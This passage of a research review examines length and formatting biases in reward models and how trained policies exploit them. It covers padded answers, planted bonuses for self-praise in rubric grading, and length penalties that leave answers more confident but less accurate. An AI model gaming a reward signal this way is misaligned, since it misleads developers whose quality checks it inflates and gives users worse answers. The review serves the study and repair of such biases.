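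Accuracy below 50% on the Hard comparisons means that style outweighs content in most of them. In 2024, the model with the best average score reached only 46.6% on them, and about 30% in mathematics and programming.

Reward models have improved a great deal since then. The table compares that model with several from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a later series by the same developer.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
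|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

The last model averages 96.0% over the three levels. *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a general language model to judge answers, reports that its best version averages 91.5% on RM-Bench. The best reward models have therefore largely overcome the biases this test measures, while small ones still show them clearly.

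Liu and colleagues also tested DPO policies as reward models in 2024. On each of four preference datasets, the DPO policy's average accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher than that of an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, but it never exceeded 62.1%.

### What a high score can hide

A reward model can also do well on the Hard comparisons because it penalizes long answers. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes this problem in models that combine separate scores for several qualities and subtract points for verbosity. The penalty can push a long correct answer's score below that of the wrong answer, which lowers accuracy on the Easy comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 results, the model SOLAR scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, the reverse of the usual pattern.

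*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark called PreferenceHack, which makes wrong answers longer, turns them into lists or gives them a more positive tone. Because it changes only the wrong answers, a model that simply preferred short answers would do well on the length test. To detect that preference, the test would also need pairs in which the right answer is longer.

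RM-Bench also covers only length and formatting. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. According to Wang and colleagues in *Patterning in Practice*, these tests found persistent biases, including ones related to length, flattery and the style of particular generators.

### Where the bias comes from

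If editing only an answer's style changes its score, the reward model must be responding to style. Such tests can therefore give strong evidence of a shortcut, as long as the edits don't change the content. They give much weaker evidence about which training pairs taught the shortcut, because they start with a model that is already trained.

A length bias could come from wide-gap pairs in which the better answer is also longer, or from close pairs whose raters favoured length. It could also exist before preference training begins, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests value biases do. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models share a training pipeline, yet the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version scores 16 points lower on the Hard comparisons than the Llama version of the same size. Part of that difference probably reflects weaker judgement of content, since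 the Qwen version also scores 9 points lower on the Normal comparisons.

Verhoeven and colleagues varied the training data, but they chose which users to leave out without regard to the quality gaps in those users' pairs. They also measured how training on a pair affects the ranking of that same pair. To find out whether wide-gap pairs teach a length bias, they would have to measure how training on those pairs affects the ranking of other pairs.

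Wang and colleagues come closer to doing this. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They gave more weight to pairs expected to raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy, and less weight to pairs expected to do the opposite. They also reversed the labels of about 5% of the pairs, then trained the model again. Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

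The prompts, answers and starting model were the same, so the weights and labels must have caused the change. This shows that preference data can control a style bias, but it doesn't show that the data created the bias, since the new weights might have offset one already in Gemma. The researchers also chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the gain on that test may overstate the improvement elsewhere.

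A pair's weight correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how much longer its chosen answer was, so length difference alone does not explain which pairs lost weight. Wang and colleagues did not examine the quality gap, but one part of the Skywork data, Magpie Ultra, resembles the easy pairs at issue. An instruction-tuned model wrote its chosen answers, and a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote the rejected ones.

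Wang and colleagues estimated that these pairs were mostly useful for all three kinds of comparison but helped most with the Easy ones, so their method reduced the pairs' weight. Pairs that taught the model about both content and style would have this effect. But the researchers did not retrain the model with only these pairs removed, and the two generators probably differ in both quality and style, so the estimates can't show which difference was responsible.

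## What a policy does with a length or format shortcut

A length bias in a reward model begins to affect users when a developer trains a policy to get higher scores from that model. During training, the policy can produce answers far longer or more heavily formatted than any in the preference data.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a policy usually answers a question in three sentences and gets one fact wrong. The reward model gives 0.5 points for correcting the fact and 0.1 points for each extra sentence, even a useless one. This length bonus would be hard to notice in ordinary preference pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one useless sentence raises an answer's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to only 52.5%. The correct answer also still outscores a wrong one that is a sentence or two longer.

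But the policy can correct the fact only once, while it can keep adding sentences. Ten useless sentences earn 1 point, twice as much as the correction.

The penalty for drifting from the starting policy limits how far this goes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best trades reward against this penalty:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

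A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that 5% of the starting policy's answers have the fact right and, independently, 5% contain the ten useless sentences. The formula then gives these results:

| | Fact is right | Ten useless sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 12.5% | 28% |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 39% | 89% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 89% | 99.9% |

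The policy becomes both more accurate and wordier, so a developer could easily mistake the whole change for progress. The result is worse if the policy is rarely right to begin with. If only 0.1% of its answers are correct at the start, training with β at 0.2 raises that to just 1.2%, but 89% of its answers are still padded.

Lamparth and colleagues also note that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. The policy depends on the size of the score differences, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Ranking accuracy therefore doesn't show how strongly a policy will exploit a reward model's errors.

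### Three causes of long answers

A policy may write long answers after training for several reasons. Raters may prefer the longer of two equally good answers, although the people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually did not. Or raters may judge only quality, but the better answer in the pairs they see is usually longer, so length still predicts the label. In either case, optimisation can then turn a slight preference for length into a large one. Some training methods also lengthen answers even when longer answers don't earn a higher reward.

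Researchers need different experiments to separate these causes. They can test raters by showing them answers that differ only in length or format. They can test the pairs by changing the data without involving raters, and test optimisation by training the policy in different ways against a fixed reward model.

### Reward gains that came with longer output

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, carried out the founding study of this problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets:

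- **WebGPT** has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions.
- **Stack** has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, where the chosen answer is the one with more upvotes.
- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs from conversations and no raters. A language model wrote both answers, after receiving an instruction to be unhelpful for the rejected one.

For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. Any gain within a band had little to do with length, and they attributed the rest of the overall gain in reward to the shift towards longer answers.

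| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that came with longer output | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The 98% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 85%. The figure for Stack may be lower because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit.

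Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and gave the highest score to answers of a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's language models, compared the resulting answers with the starting policy's. The table shows how often each alternative won.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
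| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without a drift penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, yet they did little better than a token count. The simulated raters may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training on length did but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful.

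RLCD is the most informative of the three datasets for separating the causes of the length cue. It had the strongest cue even though no rater had compared the answers, so the way pairs are made can be enough to make length predictive. Its rejected answers were deliberately unhelpful, which also makes it the closest of the three to the wide-gap pairs discussed here, although three datasets are too few to establish a trend. For WebGPT and Stack, we can't tell from the study whether people liked long answers or the better answers happened to be longer.

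Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs from Stack until longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's 203, so PPO itself was not the cause of longer answers. The same change to RLCD barely reduced the correlation between reward and length, from 0.67 to 0.62, which suggests that something other than this imbalance also led the reward model to favour longer answers.

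They also tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. In most of the pairs it found easy, the longer answer was the preferred one, and most of its confident mistakes came from favoring the longer answer.

### About 500 pairs with bold type

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested all three causes, using format instead of length. To test GPT-4 Turbo as a rater, they had it compare answers containing bold type or lists with copies that lacked that formatting. It preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version about 76% of the time, so it favours the formatting itself.

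They then planted the same preference in a reward model. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, none of which contained bold type or lists, and added a few pairs that each showed the same answer with and without formatting, with the formatted version always chosen. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted answer on 200 test pairs for each format.

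| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold type | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers added only about 500 pairs (0.70%) and set the labels themselves, so the pairs must have caused the bias. The responses in each pair did not differ in quality, which shows that a surface difference is enough to teach a format shortcut.

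So few added pairs were probably enough because no other data counteracted them. In the two-input reward model, they would change only the format weight, and the other 99% of the data, which had no bold type or lists, would not change it back. The same 500 pairs might have less effect in a dataset where many rejected answers are also formatted.

The simplest way to exploit such a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The 2024 preprint of *From Lists to Emojis* gives results for a reward model with both biases. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the policy, so it can only select from answers the policy already writes.

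DPO does change the policy. The researchers had Llama 3 write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. Bold type and lists became more common, even with the reward model whose preference data contained no formatted answers, so some of the bias may have come from the underlying language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by keeping the biased reward model fixed and starting from a policy that used less formatting. They compared one round of DPO on about 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each, in which the updated policy wrote new answers before every round. The first of the three rounds produced about as much formatting as the single round did with three times as many prompts, and the later rounds added much more. PPO also produced more formatting than the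 single round of DPO.

Training on more of the original policy's answers therefore had little effect on the bias, while letting the policy generate new ones had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. They counted formatted answers but didn't test whether the formatting made the answers worse, so the experiment shows that the bias was amplified but doesn't establish reward hacking.

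### What optimisation adds

DPO can amplify a difference in length just as strongly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences about conversations and summaries. The chosen answers were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones for conversations and 8% for summaries, but the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long. A weaker drift penalty made the answers even longer. These answers were well beyond the lengths in the training data, so the policies weren't just imitating the chosen answers. The study can't show why the chosen answers were slightly longer.

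Some of the growth in length may come from the training algorithm itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation process is sensitive to length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes a related problem in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO can make answers longer, especially wrong ones, even when the reward only checks correctness. The original GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, so every token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than it would in a short one. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also treats growing length as a problem for both learned rewards and automatic checks.

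Optimisation can make answers too short as well as too long, depending on which the reward favours. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that summaries became too long when they trained the policy for overall quality and too short when they trained it for factual consistency. The shorter summaries make sense, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

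*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of optimisation most cleanly, because it adds a known bias to the reward. A language model grades each answer, and a second judge adds a bonus if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The grade without the bonus is a separate measure of quality.

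The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. Its total reward kept rising while the original grade levelled off or fell. On a test of instruction following, a policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3%, compared with 23.7% for one rewarded for praising itself. In the other two settings the policy never began to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature.

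The policy tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature had been more common in successful answers early in training. The instruction-following runs fit this pattern, with exploitation beginning at step 116 for particular words, 301 for format and 478 for self-praise. Training on the task may first reinforce a feature that accompanies good answers, making it common enough for the policy to exploit later. Length often accompanies good answers, so a policy might find a length bonus quickly, but none of the experiments used one.

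### Longer answers under rubrics

Some developers now train policies with rubrics instead of preference pairs. A rubric lists what an answer to a particular prompt should contain, such as at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 12,519 medical prompts. The average length of its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three leading language models compared the new answers with those from before training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the new answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant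 and much less concise.

The verifier in this run was strong, so Mahmoud and colleagues look to the rubrics for an explanation. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers tended to meet more of the inclusion criteria, but length was unrelated to how many of the other criteria they met. Longer answers also made more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall.

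This evidence of harm has limits. Models judging without a rubric were instructed to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, rose from 0.21 to 0.32. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between rubrics and length as correlational, and they trained only one model in each condition. They suggest testing the link by changing the weights of the criteria or adding penalties for specific faults.

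Even so, the study shows that a policy can become verbose without anyone comparing two answers. A rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include favors longer answers, much as preference pairs do when the better answer is usually longer. The study does not separate the rubric's effect from any tendency of GRPO, the training algorithm, to lengthen answers.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar growth on questions about law and finance. Average length rose to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 for law and 2,400 for finance, whichever verifier the researchers used. A quirk of one verifier is therefore unlikely to explain the growth, but all the runs shared the same reward design and had no effective drift penalty. The researchers say they can't tell whether the extra text was useful elaboration or exploited the reward.

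## Attempts to remove the shortcut

If a model favours long answers because length predicts the labels in its training pairs, breaking that link should change what the model learns. Researchers have tried to break it by rewriting the pairs, changing the training loss, and correcting the scores of finished reward models. Most were trying to build a better reward model or chatbot rather than test the theory, so their experiments often change several things at once.

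### Revising an answer instead of replacing it

In preference data, the closest counterpart of a hard negative is a rejected answer almost the same as the chosen one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes such pairs with a method called CLAIR. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes an answer, which becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 Turbo then improves it while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen answer. In one example, Llama counts two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the number and keeps the outline, the numbered points and the bold labels.

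The researchers built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch, and the rejected answer was again Llama's own. In another, GPT-4 Turbo judged two of Llama's answers. The third used answers from other models that UltraFeedback's judge had already compared.

They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with a new loss, APO-zero. DPO can let both answers in a pair become less likely, but APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's separately:

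loss = −σ(r_chosen) + σ(r_rejected)

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to give that answer, multiplied by a constant.

The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints. Overlap is the share of distinct tokens that appear in both answers.

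| Training pairs | Overlap | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer revised (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |

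The first two rows are the most useful to compare because they share the prompts, the rejected answers and the stronger model. In every column, revising Llama's answer worked better than replacing it, by 5.6 to 10.8 points. We would expect this if irrelevant differences between two answers do harm.

Overlap can't explain all the results in the table, because the pairs from other models had the least overlap and still improved the policy. A judge had compared the answers in those pairs. In the pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, Llama's answer was always the rejected one, as it was under the worst rules in the safety experiments. Revision may limit the damage from always rejecting Llama's answer, because the chosen answer keeps much of the rejected one.

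CLAIR's lead over the judged Llama answers also depends on the test questions and the training method. With APO-zero, CLAIR led by 3 points on the June questions and 0.6 on the August ones. The judged answers did better on both sets when the training used DPO.

CLAIR does not hold length constant. The revision about restaurants also adds an unnecessary remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Training on CLAIR pairs lengthened the policy's answers by 520 characters with APO-zero and 966 with DPO, compared with 243 and 597 for training on the pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. CLAIR was the better dataset but increased length more, so its advantage can't come from removing a length shortcut. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to lengthen the answer.

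### Counterfactual pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, control length directly. They sort answers into five length bands and build two kinds of pair. In the first kind, they pair an answer with a version whose content they have damaged, for example by removing details or changing facts, while keeping it in the same band. The reward model learns to prefer the original, and length barely helps it tell the two apart.

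Kim and colleagues rewrite an answer to match its rival's length while keeping its meaning. Suppose the reward model ranks a long answer, A, above a short one, B. If most of these rewrites reverse the ranking, they conclude that length was responsible and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They report less length bias and more concise policies. The new label is the weak point because it comes from the reward model they are trying to repair. A classifier checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, but a small loss of useful detail could also reverse a close ranking.

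In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, researchers selected Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given unwanted feature, such as jargon. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the prompt, the chosen answer and the label the same. They then trained existing reward models further on these pairs mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

Disagreement with the human majority, which the paper calls miscalibration, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The average hides large differences between features:

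| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The two increases make sense because the reward models had not originally overvalued either feature. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they trained the models to penalize it.

In the two-input reward model, adding one (−3, 1) pair, with the chosen answer shorter and better, for each original (3, 1) pair would eventually bring the length weight to zero. With twice as many, the weight would settle at about −0.12, and the model would score the shorter of two equally good answers higher. The right number of corrective pairs therefore depends on how strong the bias is, and lists may not have needed any.

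### Answers paired with other prompts

These methods need someone to name the feature first. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by pairing each answer with prompts it wasn't written for.

One method adds to each prompt the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts. Each of the prompt's own two answers beats all four borrowed ones, which gives eight new comparisons, and the borrowed answers tie with each other, which gives six more. Across the dataset, each answer wins four of the new comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Only its relevance to the prompt changes, so its length, formatting and stock phrases can't predict whether it wins.

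The drawback is that an off-topic answer is a very easy negative, like the snowfield beside the brown dog. Liu and colleagues expected most of the new comparisons to be too easy, so they first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on half of them, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This amounts to a search for hard negatives. The comparisons they kept and the original 700,000 pairs came to 2.4 million examples.

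Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, mostly because accuracy on Chat-Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The new comparisons reward relevance, and a wrong solution to a math problem is as relevant as a right one.

The researchers also trained policies with DPO, using each reward model to label the policy's own answers. With the new reward model, the policy had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and its answers averaged 1,723 characters. With the ordinary reward model, the win rate was 33.5% and the average length was 2,416 characters. ODIN, a method that learns separate scores for length and quality and then discards the length score, had a win rate of 48.3%. Leaving out the ties made little difference to the win rate or the length, even though ties should be especially good at weakening a length preference.

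The new reward model had over three times as much training data, which may explain some of its lead. In a further experiment, closer to the stamped digits in the image studies, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the chosen answers and trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. They then had each model pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the same phrase. The model trained on recombined answers picked answers with the planted phrase less often, even though the researchers had not specified which phrase to ignore.

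### Penalising several features at once

Removing one difference at a time did not repair the safety-trained policies, possibly because other differences remained. Ye and colleagues address several together with a change to the loss, which they call PRISM (it has no connection with the PRISM dataset of conversations). They measure length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and have GPT-4o rate features such as sycophancy. The loss for a pair is

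loss = −log σ(d − λ₁K) + λ₂R

As before, d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ greatly. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward model's scores and each feature across a batch.

The first term gives pairs of similar-looking answers more influence by requiring a slightly larger lead, much as implicit feature modification does for images. But λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so the term raises the gradient factor by at most about 10%. The correlation penalty is more direct, since the model can reduce it only by making its scores less predictable from the listed features.

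On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 87.8% with PRISM, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model of the same size. Ye and colleagues also report almost no correlation between PRISM's scores and the length, tone or sycophancy of the answers in RM-Bench.

PRISM's accuracy on RM-Bench is harder to reconcile with that result. It was 90.6% on Easy comparisons and 46.9% on Hard ones, a gap of 43.7 points. The 2024 Skywork model, which had no such penalty, had a gap of 42.4. One possible reason is that bold type and headings were not among the listed features. Another is that a correlation across all questions can hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question, if answers to questions that need long answers tend to get low scores.

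The choice of features is also debatable, because GPT-4o rated creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy, and a developer would normally want a reward model's scores to correlate with helpfulness.

### Giving sensitive pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs but change how much each one counts. Before training, they use fixed rules to edit the surface of each chosen answer, for example by stripping headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions. A pair's sensitivity is the average change in the chosen answer's lead, plus a penalty for edits that make it lose. The pair's weight is then

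weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

In the two-input example, removing the extra length from the chosen answer would cut its lead from 4 points to 0.4. The sensitivity would be 3.6, so the pair would get the minimum weight of 0.1, while a length-matched pair would keep its full weight.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
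|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Hard accuracy rose without a matching fall on Easy, so the models did not simply learn to penalize elaborate answers. Both kinds of training used the same prompts, answers and labels, so this is good evidence that the sensitive pairs had been strengthening the style bias. A gap of at least 36 points remained between Easy and Hard.

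Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's Hard accuracy to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Updating them more often gave steadily better results. Lowering some weights evidently helps only if they are the right ones, and the right ones change as the model learns, just as hard negatives do.

Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited answers as extra pairs. This lowered the smaller model's average on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on how much the extra pairs counted, both still above the 69.0% from ordinary training. Fixed rules sometimes remove useful content, and this probably does less harm when the edits only affect a pair's weight.

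### When length is part of the quality

A simpler approach leaves training unchanged and subtracts the effect of length from the reward model's scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two such corrections on the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed amount per character. The other uses locally weighted regression to estimate how scores vary with length, then subtracts the estimated effect.

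| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed amount per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron adjustment | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression reversed the bias and left the average unchanged. Shinoda and colleagues' method, in the last row, finds neurons whose activity tracks length, bold type and three other features, and holds that activity at typical values. It avoids the loss of accuracy on Easy comparisons but does not improve FsfairX's accuracy on Hard ones. On a smaller reward model, it raised Hard accuracy by about 2 points.

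The more basic objection to these corrections is that people sometimes have good reasons to want a longer answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two prompts. More detail may help when the request is to explain something as if to a five-year-old, but a question about what makes garlic spicy needs only a short reply. A correction that treats both prompts alike will therefore be wrong for one of them.

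The ALBM method learns a quality score, a length score and a third quantity that depends only on the prompt and determines how much the length score counts. It was compared on WebGPT with ODIN and with training on data balanced so that longer and shorter answers win equally often.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
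| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs won by the longer answer length-sensitive, and see the rise in errors on these pairs from 19.5% to about 45% as a drawback of uniform correction. But they sorted the pairs by which answer won, without checking whether the prompt called for detail. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would get all of these pairs right and all the pairs won by the shorter answer wrong. Removing a length bias therefore has to raise the error rate on pairs won by the longer answer, whether or not the raters had good reasons for preferring length.

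The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, but it is ambiguous in the same way. If WebGPT's raters were biased towards long answers, a less biased reward model would agree with them less often. ALBM was more accurate than both uniform corrections in all five combinations of dataset and model tested, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only two.

They also found that the link between length and people's ratings varied among online forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. ALBM's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than ODIN's did. This supports the idea that the right allowance for length depends on the question, though it doesn't show that people on any forum were right to prefer longer answers.

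Finally, they trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The ordinary policy's answers averaged 261 tokens. The balanced-data policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, winning 25% of comparisons and losing 45%. ODIN's averaged 206 tokens, winning 28% and losing 31%. ALBM's averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% and losing 28%. GPT-4o may be biased towards longer answers too, but that wouldn't explain ALBM's result, because its answers were shorter on average than the ordinary policy's.

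### When one bias replaces another

A policy that can no longer gain by writing more may find another way to raise its score. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and tested it by adding a length penalty to reinforcement learning:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Each run trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. λ was set to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each setting. At λ = 8, shortening an answer by 50 tokens earns it 4 points.

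| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the policy was not significantly more likely to give in to users. Training without the penalty did not affect confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

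The policy's answers sounded more confident but got more facts wrong. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the added confidence to the length penalty, which they argue discourages hedging.

The experiment clearly shows a harmful side effect, but the cause is less certain. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 0.04. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact before stating it, which could reduce accuracy without any new bias. The reward model used here also has a fairly small style bias by RM-Bench's measure, so the penalty may have removed mostly useful text.

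The researchers do distinguish these possibilities in principle. They classify a correction by what happens to the policy's true quality and to its other superficial features:

| True quality | Other superficial features stay the same | Another superficial feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

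They place their own result in the bottom right cell. Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias.

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. The outcome also depends on the policy. Suppose one policy's short answers tend to be overconfident, while another's are no more confident than its long ones. The same length penalty would make the first policy more overconfident and leave the second's confidence unchanged, even though the reward model and its test results would be identical in both cases.

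A developer can tell the outcomes apart only by comparing the answers that policies produce with and without the correction, and measuring both their quality and their other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. A bias that nobody measured could still grow, whether the correction is a single penalty or a method like PRISM that corrects a list of features.

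A survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found that none reported all the evidence needed to show that the correction worked. In five of them, including Bu and colleagues' paper, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect.

A standard check can also mislead about the locally weighted regression, which removed the average length bias by making opposite errors cancel. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the regression to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer answers.

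### How far this resembles the trade-off under hard negatives
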